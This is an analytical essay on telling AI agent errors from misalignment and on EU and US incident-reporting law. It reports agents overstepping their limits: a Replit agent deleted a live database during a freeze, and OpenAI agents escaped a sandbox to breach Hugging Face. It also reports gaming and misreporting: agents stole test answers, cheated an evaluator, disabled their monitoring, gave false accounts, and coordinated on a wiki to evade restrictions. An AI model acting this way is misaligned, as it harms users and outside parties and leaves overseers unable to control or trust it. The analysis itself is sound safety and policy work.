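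Other security researchers now list such problems separately. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) has one entry for specification gaming and another for strategic and deceptive misalignment. An agent's own misbehavior can also cause a security breach. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, attributes a breach at the AI company Hugging Face to reward hacking by an agent looking for the answers to a test. Hugging Face needed protection against an intruder, and the people running the test needed to know what their own agent would do to pass.

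Of these security schemes, the cyber agencies' guidance goes furthest towards testing an agent's goals. In one example, an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. The agencies also warn that agents may hide their abilities, misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, or behave differently when evaluated. They advise developers to test for specification gaming and to vary test conditions, including timing and whether other agents are present. They admit that current evaluation methods have serious gaps.

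Their recommendation that operators watch for goal drift by comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline shows how hard it is to adapt security habits to this problem. The comparison works if an attacker has rewritten the agent's instructions. It would have missed the fault at the rental company, where the written objective would have been "keep the customer records accurate" before, during and after the deletion. The fault lay in what training had taught the agent to do with that objective.

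A more promising recommendation is to flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour. The rental company could put a few dozen genuine but messy customer records into a copy of its database, leave the agent to work on them for a week, and count how many remained. The copy should look as much like the real database as possible, so that the agent is unlikely to recognise the test.

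## Telling an error from misalignment in a real case

A company can repeat a test on a copy of its database as often as it likes, but after a real incident an investigator has to explain a single deletion from some logs and whatever the agent wrote about it. A well-known case dates from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI, spent 12 days building software with a coding agent from Replit.

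Lemkin had declared a code and action freeze, so the agent should have changed nothing. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted a live company database. According to Tom's Hardware, he asked the agent whether it had done so without permission during the freeze, and it said it had.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work in this case. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data manually anyway and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. NDTV reported that he also accused the agent of lying and of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

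Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem to determine what had happened. Without waiting for the postmortem, the company began automatically separating development databases from production databases, so that an agent working on unfinished software could not reach live data. It also improved its rollback system and worked on a "planning-only" mode, in which a user can discuss changes with the agent without putting live code at risk.

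### One deletion under seven frameworks

The case falls into quite different categories depending on the framework. In the table below, only the OWASP classification comes from the framework's own leaders, in the launch announcement by Sotiropoulos and colleagues. The others come from applying each framework's definitions to the reported facts.

| Framework | Where the Replit deletion belongs | Why |
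| --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | Malfunctions, under reliability | The agent did not do what its user intended, but people could still stop it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Probably outside them | General coding is not a listed use |
| EU code of practice for models | Loss of control on a literal reading, but too small to be a systemic risk | Lemkin could not reliably direct the agent, but the harm stayed within one company |
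| NIST framework | A lack of reliability and safety, plus confabulation for the false statements | The system lacked these qualities, whatever the cause |
| OWASP list | Rogue agents | Misalignment, concealment and self-directed action |
| Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy | A safety failure | No attacker took part |
| Cyber agencies' guidance | Privilege and behaviour risks | The agent could alter live data, and it acted against an instruction |

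Most of these labels would be correct whether the agent had made an error or was misaligned. The OWASP label is the exception because misalignment and concealment are claims about why the agent acted as it did. The public record establishes that the agent disobeyed an instruction and made at least one false statement, but not that it had a conflicting goal or made the statement to hide something.

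Whether an incident was an error or misalignment hardly matters to a company deciding which permissions to remove. It matters more to someone who wants to know how common misalignment is. If they count every agent that ignores an instruction and then gives a false account as misaligned, their total will include many agents that were only confused.

### Whether Lemkin lost control

The case also depends heavily on what loss of control means. Stix and colleagues collected definitions from research and policy documents, including the 2024 Gladstone Action Plan and an emergency preparedness report from the research organisation RAND. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, gives another definition.

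US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put a much broader one into their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill they introduced in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such incidents are.

| Source of the definition | What has to happen | Does the Replit case fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | Control becomes extremely costly or impossible to regain | No |
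| Gladstone Action Plan | A future system escapes all human efforts to contain its impact | No |
| RAND | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system, with potentially catastrophic results | No |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes | Probably not, because Lemkin recovered the data |
| EU code of practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes, on a literal reading |
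| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The system departs from its instructions, rules or intended goals in any of several ways | Yes |

The bill lists seven alternatives. A system can behave contrary to its instructions or programming, deviate from rules that people have set, or change its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation. It can also exceed its intended scope, pursue goals its designers or operators did not intend, or subvert oversight or shutdown. Finally, it can otherwise behave unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

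The Replit agent fits the first alternative because it acted contrary to an instruction. The rental company's agent with the faulty filter also fits, as would an agent that booked the wrong train. The phrase about harm to humanity might exclude such cases if it applied to the whole list, but it reads more naturally as applying only to the last item.

The definition's breadth is a limited problem in a bill that asks a department to evaluate risks, because officials can set the trivial cases aside. But they can't use the definition to separate errors from misalignment. Only the alternative about unintended goals is specifically about misalignment, and an incident can meet the definition without meeting that alternative.

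The EU code's definition is harder to apply. Stix and colleagues observe that if loss of control only requires losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model, it is already happening. Besides the Replit deletion, they cite OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought a product when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before making purchases.

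Stix and colleagues think the code's drafters did not intend such a broad reading, and give two reasons. First, the concrete scenarios they found in the literature on loss of control all describe far greater harm. Second, the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and an incident as small as the Replit deletion could hardly qualify as one. The second reason is stronger because it rests on the code's own text, while the first depends on what researchers have chosen to write about. Stix and colleagues therefore classify the Replit case as a *deviation*, the lowest of their three degrees, rather than as loss of control.

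### How Apollo drew the line at $1.4 billion

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research arrived at their degrees by reviewing 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for scenarios, meaning passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about a harmful outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions: those in the EU code, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Only 12 of these described an outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost.

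Of the 12 scenarios, four end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics and two involve damage to critical infrastructure. The other four are one each of war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and human manipulation. For about half of the scenarios, Stix and colleagues found an existing cost estimate for the same or a very similar event, and they made rough calculations for the rest.

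They plotted the 12 scenarios on a graph with two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. Persistence does not include the difficulty of repairing the damage afterwards. If Lemkin had never recovered his data, the deletion would have been more severe but no harder to interrupt.

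Deviation becomes *bounded loss of control* at a cost of about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues based this figure on a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes. *Strict loss of control* is at the other end of the graph, with human extinction.

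Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, with $1 at 0 and $550 trillion at 100:

position = 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

The $1.4 billion threshold comes out at about 62. Each tenfold increase in cost adds nearly 7 points, so a $1 million incident would be at about 41. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, which puts it at about 71.

Money works reasonably well for comparing orders of magnitude. It puts a blackout, a pandemic and a war on one scale, so officials can compare an AI incident with disasters they already plan for. Stix and colleagues also have evidence that costs tend to rise with duration, for example in power cuts and heatwaves, which supports using cost as a rough guide to persistence.

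The graph uses the same cost estimate for both axes, so every scenario has the same score for severity as for persistence, and the 12 points lie along a diagonal line. The graph cannot show whether severe events are also hard to stop, because that assumption is built into the scoring.

Suppose an agent disrupted card payments across a continent for an hour, at a cost of $5 billion, until an engineer switched it off. Its cost would place it in bounded loss of control, which covers events that are difficult to contain, even though one engineer contained it. Now suppose an agent copied itself onto thousands of home computers, where it did almost nothing but nobody could find all the copies. Its low cost would make it a deviation, which is defined as easy to contain. The second agent is probably the greater misalignment concern. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that money may not be the perfect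 proxy, and they list scenarios where severity and persistence diverge as a subject for future research.

The distribution of the scenarios is also weak evidence for where the border should be. People who write about the future dangers of AI tend to describe catastrophes, so the collection is unlikely to include small incidents. Requiring a cost estimate may favour extreme outcomes further, because extinction is unusually easy to price, as Stix and colleagues note. No scenario fell between $1.4 billion and $30 billion, so a border at $10 billion would have sorted all 12 the same way.

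The Replit deletion can still be called a deviation, because it was a small incident that people contained quickly and would count as one under any plausible threshold. Stix and colleagues also say that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse. The amount of harm done is a poor way to identify those, because an incident that does little harm can reveal a dangerous tendency.

### Warning levels instead of costs

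Tkeshelashvili and colleagues focus on such early signs. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, in which analysts choose the signs to look for in advance and then record each documented case. Their seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation) and gradual drift in behaviour.

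The documented cases determine a warning level:

- *Level 0* is normal operation, with no signs.
- *Level 1* means that signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests.
- *Level 2* covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign.
- *Level 3* means several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern.
- *Level 4* covers widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm.
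- *Level 5* means that control has fundamentally failed, corrections no longer work, and there is harm at scale with few ways to contain it.

On its own, the Replit deletion looks like level 2, an isolated incident in real use. But it also caused measurable harm, which is one of the conditions for level 4, and the summary of the levels is unclear about whether an incident must meet all of those conditions or only one. If one is enough, almost any damaging incident would qualify for level 4.

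An analyst has to decide what caused the behaviour before choosing the warning level, because the warning signs themselves depend on the cause. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe deception as the systematic production of false beliefs, and they include the concealment of errors under self-preserving behaviour. The Replit agent's fake reports to Lemkin could count as both if it produced them to hide its bugs, but might count as neither if it was filling gaps with plausible text.

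### Two triggers that can look alike

Stix and colleagues write that "pure malfunction" could also trigger a loss of control. In that case, the system stops working as intended for a reason other than misalignment, such as a software failure. In their example, users of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models, found a strange string of characters so rare that the models had practically never used it. When somebody asked what the string referred to, the model explained the word "distribute". Nobody would suppose from this that the model had a goal of talking about distribution.

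Both malfunction and misalignment can be dangerous if the system already has the capabilities, access and permissions to do great damage. Stix and colleagues call this condition a state of vulnerability. They conclude that solving misalignment would not remove the danger, because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction in some other way. Replit's customers faced a small version of this danger as long as an agent working on unfinished software could alter a live database.

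The example of the strange string is unusually clear. At Replit, each piece of evidence fits either trigger.

The agent might have deleted the data in error. After nine days of work, the instruction to change nothing might have dropped out of the text the model could still process. Or the agent might not have recognised that its command would affect live data, which is plausible because Replit did not yet automatically separate live databases from development ones. But the agent might also have learned in training that finishing a task earns a reward, and have come to treat prohibitions as obstacles, which would be misalignment.

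The agent's false statement that a rollback would not restore the deleted database may have been an honest mistake. The Stack quotes an explanation of the feature, according to which a rollback reverses database changes and affects the "entire development environment". The deleted database was in production, so an agent with access to this text might have concluded that a rollback did not cover it. The statement also made the damage look worse than it was, which is an odd choice for an agent trying to hide its failure.

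If Lemkin's account is right, the fake data and reports are better evidence of misalignment. An agent that has learned that good-looking results win approval might invent them. But language models also invent material to fill gaps when there is nothing to gain from it, so an investigator would want to check whether the fabrications consistently made the agent's work look better.

The agent's confession is very weak evidence of its motives. Lemkin's question contained the accusation, and a language model tends to produce an answer that fits the conversation. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin also had the agent write an apology email and found lies or half-truths in it. If the agent's account of the facts was unreliable, there is no good reason to trust what it said about its motives.

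The session's records would be more useful, because they could show whether the freeze was still in the text that the model was processing, what the agent wrote before it ran the command, and whether it had checked which database it was connected to. But even a developer with good access to its own systems may not be able to tell error from misalignment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened their safety monitoring, and said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

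### What the agent knew

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a more exact criterion, which separates misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew. Masad's reaction leaves little doubt about what Replit, the developer, intended, so the classification depends on what the agent knew.

Shah and colleagues define knowledge through the reasons for an output, to avoid a debate about machine minds. An *intrinsic* reason is present in the system or its training. A reason counts as intrinsic if researchers could in principle train a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it, even if the model can't put it into words. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the outside world. In their example, a system jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because the system had no information about the funeral.

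Harm is misalignment if it comes from an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. Such a reason can be a faulty input to training, such as a badly chosen reward, or a flaw in the model's beliefs or goals. This gives clear answers for some versions of the Replit case:

- If the software had cut the freeze instruction from the text before the model processed it, the deletion was a mistake.
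- If the database carried a label that wrongly identified it as a test copy, the deletion was also a mistake.
- If training had rewarded the agent for getting around restrictions, and it got around this one, the deletion was misalignment.

The case is difficult to classify under the most ordinary explanation, which is that the freeze instruction was still in the text but the agent gave it too little weight among thousands of other lines. The reason would then lie inside the model, a probe might well detect it, and Replit would not endorse it. This looks like misalignment under the definition of intrinsic reasons. But Shah and colleagues also write that mistakes happen because a system lacks capabilities or information, and an agent that loses track of an instruction in a long session lacks a capability.

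Their examples raise the same problem. They class a system's recommendation to put glue on pizza as a mistake, because the system failed to recognise that its source was sarcastic. But the sarcasm was in the text, so a probe might have found some trace of it in the system. They class a lending system biased against minorities as misaligned, although it need not have anything like a goal of harming them. The criterion therefore makes misalignment much broader than most people would expect and leaves its boundary with incompetence unclear.

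Applying it also requires probing the model's internal activity, which the model's developer can record but a customer like Lemkin cannot. Finding the freeze instruction in that activity would show that the information was available to the model, but not what part the instruction played in the decision to run the command. To find that out, researchers would have to change the internal signal and see whether the agent still deleted the database.

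The criterion still helps investigators decide where to look. Shah and colleagues regard misalignment as a property of the system itself, so researchers can assess it for a given input by examining the model. To find the cause of a mistake, they also have to examine the surroundings, such as missing labels or information that never reached the system. An investigator at Replit could start with the easier task, checking what information the agent had. If that included the freeze and the database's status, it would be worth going on to examine the model.

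### Repeating the task many times

Another method does without any judgement about what a model knows. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same task and measured how consistent their failures were. They began with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much the individual results differ from that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the *error-incoherence*:

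error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Hägele and colleagues add up a model's variance on each question in a set and divide the sum by its total error. The result is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

Suppose the rental company wants an agent to delete exactly 20 old test accounts. It tests three agents and runs each one four times, using a fresh copy of the database each time.

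| Agent | Accounts deleted in each run | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Erratic | 0, 40, 0, 40 | 20 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| Mixed | 20, 40, 20, 40 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The consistent agent misses the target by 20 on average, so its squared bias is 400. The erratic agent is right on average, but each of its runs is 20 away from that average, so its variance is 400. The two agents have the same total error but need different repairs. The company could look for whatever makes the consistent agent double the number, while for the erratic agent it might compare several runs before changing the real database.

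Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They generally ran each question at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured how far the model's probabilities lay from the right answer instead of using squared distance. Two alternative measures gave similar results.

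Hägele and colleagues' most consistent finding was that failures became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so to check whether difficulty explained this, they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate.

Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, errors tended to become less consistent with size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seem to have learned the right objective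 sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

Averaging the answers from several runs cut the variance in proportion to the number of runs and left the bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but it cannot undo an agent's action, such as deleting a database.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems will fail on complex tasks more often in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. That would favour an error as the explanation for the Replit case, since the agent had been working for days. The support is modest because the models they tested date from 2025 and their benchmark tasks were much shorter than Lemkin's project.

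Bias also differs from misalignment. An agent that misreads a date format the same way every time has a large bias but no conflicting goal. Low variance in an agent's errors is a sign of a systematic problem, which could be a bug. A misaligned agent could look erratic if it misbehaved only when it judged that nobody was watching and that judgement changed from run to run.

The study also offers little evidence about badly chosen rewards. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers wanted. They believe the second gap was not significant in their tasks, where the correct answer was known. They worry it would come to dominate where the objective is poor, because more capable models would follow the objective more closely. The rental company's agent that learned to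 prefer empty records would delete everything in every run, with an error-incoherence of 0. Because of this concern, Hägele and colleagues think their results make research on reward hacking and goal misspecification relatively more important.

The measure cannot classify a single deletion, since one run has no variance. But a developer with a good record of the session could create more runs. Replit could have restored the project on an isolated copy to the moment before the deletion, with the whole conversation in place, and let the agent continue 30 times. During a freeze, the correct result is no changes at all. If the agent deleted the database in one of the 30 runs, the original deletion was probably erratic. If it did so in 28, Replit could change one condition at a time, such as repeating the freeze instruction just before the command or clearly labelling the database as live. If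 the deletions then stopped, the likely cause would be a lost instruction or a missing label. If the agent kept deleting a clearly labelled database straight after a reminder to change nothing, confusion would be a much less likely explanation.

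## Which agent incidents must be reported

A company may have only a few days to report what went wrong with an agent, but replaying the agent's session 30 times can take weeks. Legislators have therefore based reporting duties mainly on facts that a company can establish early. The duty to report an event depends on who the company is, what harm occurred and what caused it. If all three meet the law's criteria, the company must report by a deadline.

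The EU AI Act requires companies to report *serious incidents*, while the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require them to report *critical safety incidents*. Both definitions depend mostly on harm, so a company may have to report an ordinary error that kills someone but not a misaligned agent that hurts nobody.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

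- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition does not distinguish between causes, so a faulty filter, a thief's hidden instruction and a misleading score in training would all count if they led to one of these outcomes. An indirect link is enough, as when a hospital's agent recommends the wrong dose and a nurse gives it to the patient.

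Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems. The provider must report to the product safety regulator (the "market surveillance authority") in the country where the incident happened. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the time limit starts once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may send an incomplete report first and the full one later.

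Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code of practice sets deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not.

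| Outcome | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of practice: most capable models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harm | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the latest dates, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches is odd, because Article 3(49) does not list such breaches among the outcomes that make an incident serious.

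Whether the provider of the rental company's hiring agent must report a fault depends heavily on the harm it causes. If the agent marked women down, it would probably breach EU anti-discrimination law, and the provider would have to report this once the high-risk rules for hiring apply in December 2027. If the agent had instead learned to omit candidates' weaknesses from its summaries, the company might hire some bad mechanics, but it is hard to say whose fundamental rights the agent would have infringed. The provider might therefore never have to report this second fault, although it is the clearer case of misalignment.

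Even the discrimination case is complicated. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the fundamental rights test as an example of a legal threshold that companies cannot easily apply in practice. Before they could apply it, somebody would have to list all the relevant duties, decide what infringes each of them, and work out which signs of infringement a developer could see in its own data.

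Causation is harder to establish when several agents are involved. One criticism of the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, made in Tech Policy Press, is that it focuses on single agents and single events and assumes that each harm has one cause. Suppose a rental company combines one firm's agent, which extracts facts from job applications, with another firm's agent, which scores them, and women receive low scores only when the two are used together. Each provider could test its own agent, find nothing wrong and conclude that a causal link to the low scores was unlikely.

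The agent that deleted the rental company's customer records falls outside both articles because it is not a high-risk system and Article 55's duties fall on the provider of the underlying model. The company might still have to report the deletion under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which treats accidental destruction of personal data as a breach and generally allows 72 hours to report one. A data protection authority could learn of the incident before any AI regulator does.

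### Critical safety incidents in three US states

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report agents that break out of their restrictions, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The main reporting duties come from state laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will do so at the start of 2027. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the three laws define a critical safety incident identically.

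The laws apply to frontier developers. In California, this means companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Firms that only build agents on somebody else's model have no duty to report. An event must then belong to one of four kinds:

- *Access to model weights.* Someone gains unauthorised access to the numbers that make up a trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
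- *Catastrophic harm.* A catastrophic risk materialises, which in California means that a single incident kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or damages property at a cost above $1 billion.
- *Loss of control.* The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- *Deception of the developer.* A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

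Only deception can be reportable without actual harm. To be reportable, it must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

These thresholds are very high. Suppose a fault in a widely used model led agents to wipe the records of 10,000 rental firms, at a cost of $50,000 each. The damage would total $500 million, but the developer would not have to report it unless someone was hurt or the model had deceived the developer. The competing definitions of loss of control also matter less here than elsewhere, because even a complete loss of control is not reportable under that heading until it injures someone.

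In California, the developer has 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority such as the police if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fischer and Presta report that New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours.

The high bar for reporting was a political choice. San Francisco Public Press reported that California lawmakers weakened a provision on hacking incidents so that it would apply only when physical harm occurred, while New York's bill at the time also covered incidents that only risked serious harm. New York has since adopted California's definition. To address opposition, California lawmakers also raised the revenue threshold at which developers face the law's heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to a State Assembly analysis.

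### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped a closed test environment during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure their full ability.

The agents left that environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had told them to hack, but only inside the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. It knew then that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging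 Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

Nobody was injured, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. But an outside company had to fight off an attack that no person had ordered. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, said the breach should be "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously" (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*).

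### Whether the EU's duty applied

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to, starting with who the duty covers. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the Centre for European Policy think tank, Küsters concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. The evaluation was internal, the affected model was unreleased, and Article 55 applies to models already on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding capability tests before release.

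The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to MLex (2026), but it is unclear how that applies to tests that were meant to stay in the laboratory. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption covers models that break out of their tests.

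The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, argues that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product, available in Europe, so its provider already had a duty to report serious incidents. This seems the best reply, since Article 55 doesn't require the incident to happen while a customer is using the model. But the argument works only because a released model was involved. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, and if that model had acted alone, the same break-in might have been exempt from reporting.

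GPT-5.6 Sol had also become widely available only on 9 July, according to Kahn and Forlini. The same incident in the spring might therefore have had a different legal status, although it would have been no less dangerous to Hugging Face.

The harm may also fall outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, Hugging Face recovered, and Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably fits none of the four outcomes in Article 3(49). The Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

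OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so it had good reason to file a report however a court might later interpret Article 3(49). A company that had not signed could more easily have argued that it did not have to report to the AI Office.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

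### Whether California's duty applied

An official at California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Without a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage, it could have qualified only under the deception category.

KQED explains the result by saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI was testing whether its models could carry out hacking tasks in a closed environment. They are probably right, since a test of hacking ability is not a test of whether a model will deceive its developer. KQED's reading would exempt almost anything that went wrong during a safety test.

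In July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have, because they bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers, but might instead have simply used every available means to solve the task. Public accounts did not yet establish whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations from May to July "cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it". This finding makes deception more plausible, though a lawyer could still argue that fooling an evaluator about a test result differs from subverting the developer's controls.

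Arnold and Llerena's main doubt is whether the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, because they consider it too far removed from mass injury or enormous property damage. SB 53 names autonomous cyberattacks and evading the developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and these agents did both, which supports the opposite view. But the law also requires a risk of harm on a catastrophic scale, and breaking into one company is weak evidence that they could cause a billion dollars of damage.

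The word "increased" is also a problem because an increase has to be measured from a starting point. A developer that already believed its models could break into other companies might say the incident had not changed its estimate of the risk, while one that had underestimated its models would have more to report. The rule could therefore be most lenient toward a developer that knew about the danger and ran the test anyway.

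The developer also has to make all these judgements before anyone outside the company has seen the evidence. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is meant to produce the information that would show whether a model had deceived anyone or posed a greater risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that it was still strong but the work was not done.

### The German wiki

Another incident came to light in September. In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents had posted about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). They used the messages to swap answers to test questions and share ways around the restrictions meant to contain them.

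Outside researchers discovered this and published their findings. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and called it misalignment. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report", according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP story.

Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* nevertheless stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's on-the-record statement is better evidence that a report existed by then. It does not show that OpenAI reported promptly, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that Regnier would not say when the report arrived.

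It is also unclear which deadline OpenAI had to meet. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. The Next Web concludes that the code sets no obvious deadline when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no concrete consequences. Yet the wiki is at least as good an example of misalignment as many incidents that do damage, because the agents kept using a forbidden channel to help each other evade restrictions, rather than misreading a single instruction.

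The wiki also shows that a duty to report does little when the developer has not noticed the incident. Companies learned of several other incidents late, or disclosed them late.

| Incident in 2026 | How it came to light | What the authorities received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office |
| OpenAI agents on DSEwiki | Outside researchers found the messages | An EU incident report, on an undisclosed date |
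| OpenAI agents at RubyGems, a software registry | Outside security researchers published an account | No formal EU report by 18 September, according to Euractiv |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI discovered it | An email to a general public inbox, a month later |
| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google about it | Not reported by Fischer and Presta |

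OpenAI disputes part of the RubyGems account. It said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, the case probably would not qualify as a serious incident, but a regulator that received no report had less chance to check OpenAI's version.

### Malfunction, hazard or misalignment

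Public bodies have also labelled these events differently. The OECD runs a monitor that sorts AI-related news into *incidents*, where harm has occurred, and *hazards*, where it plausibly could. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* classifies the breach as an incident caused by a malfunction that disrupted critical infrastructure. The infrastructure label is generous, because many developers rely on Hugging Face but it is not critical in the way a power grid is. The EU's definition would also require the disruption to be irreversible.

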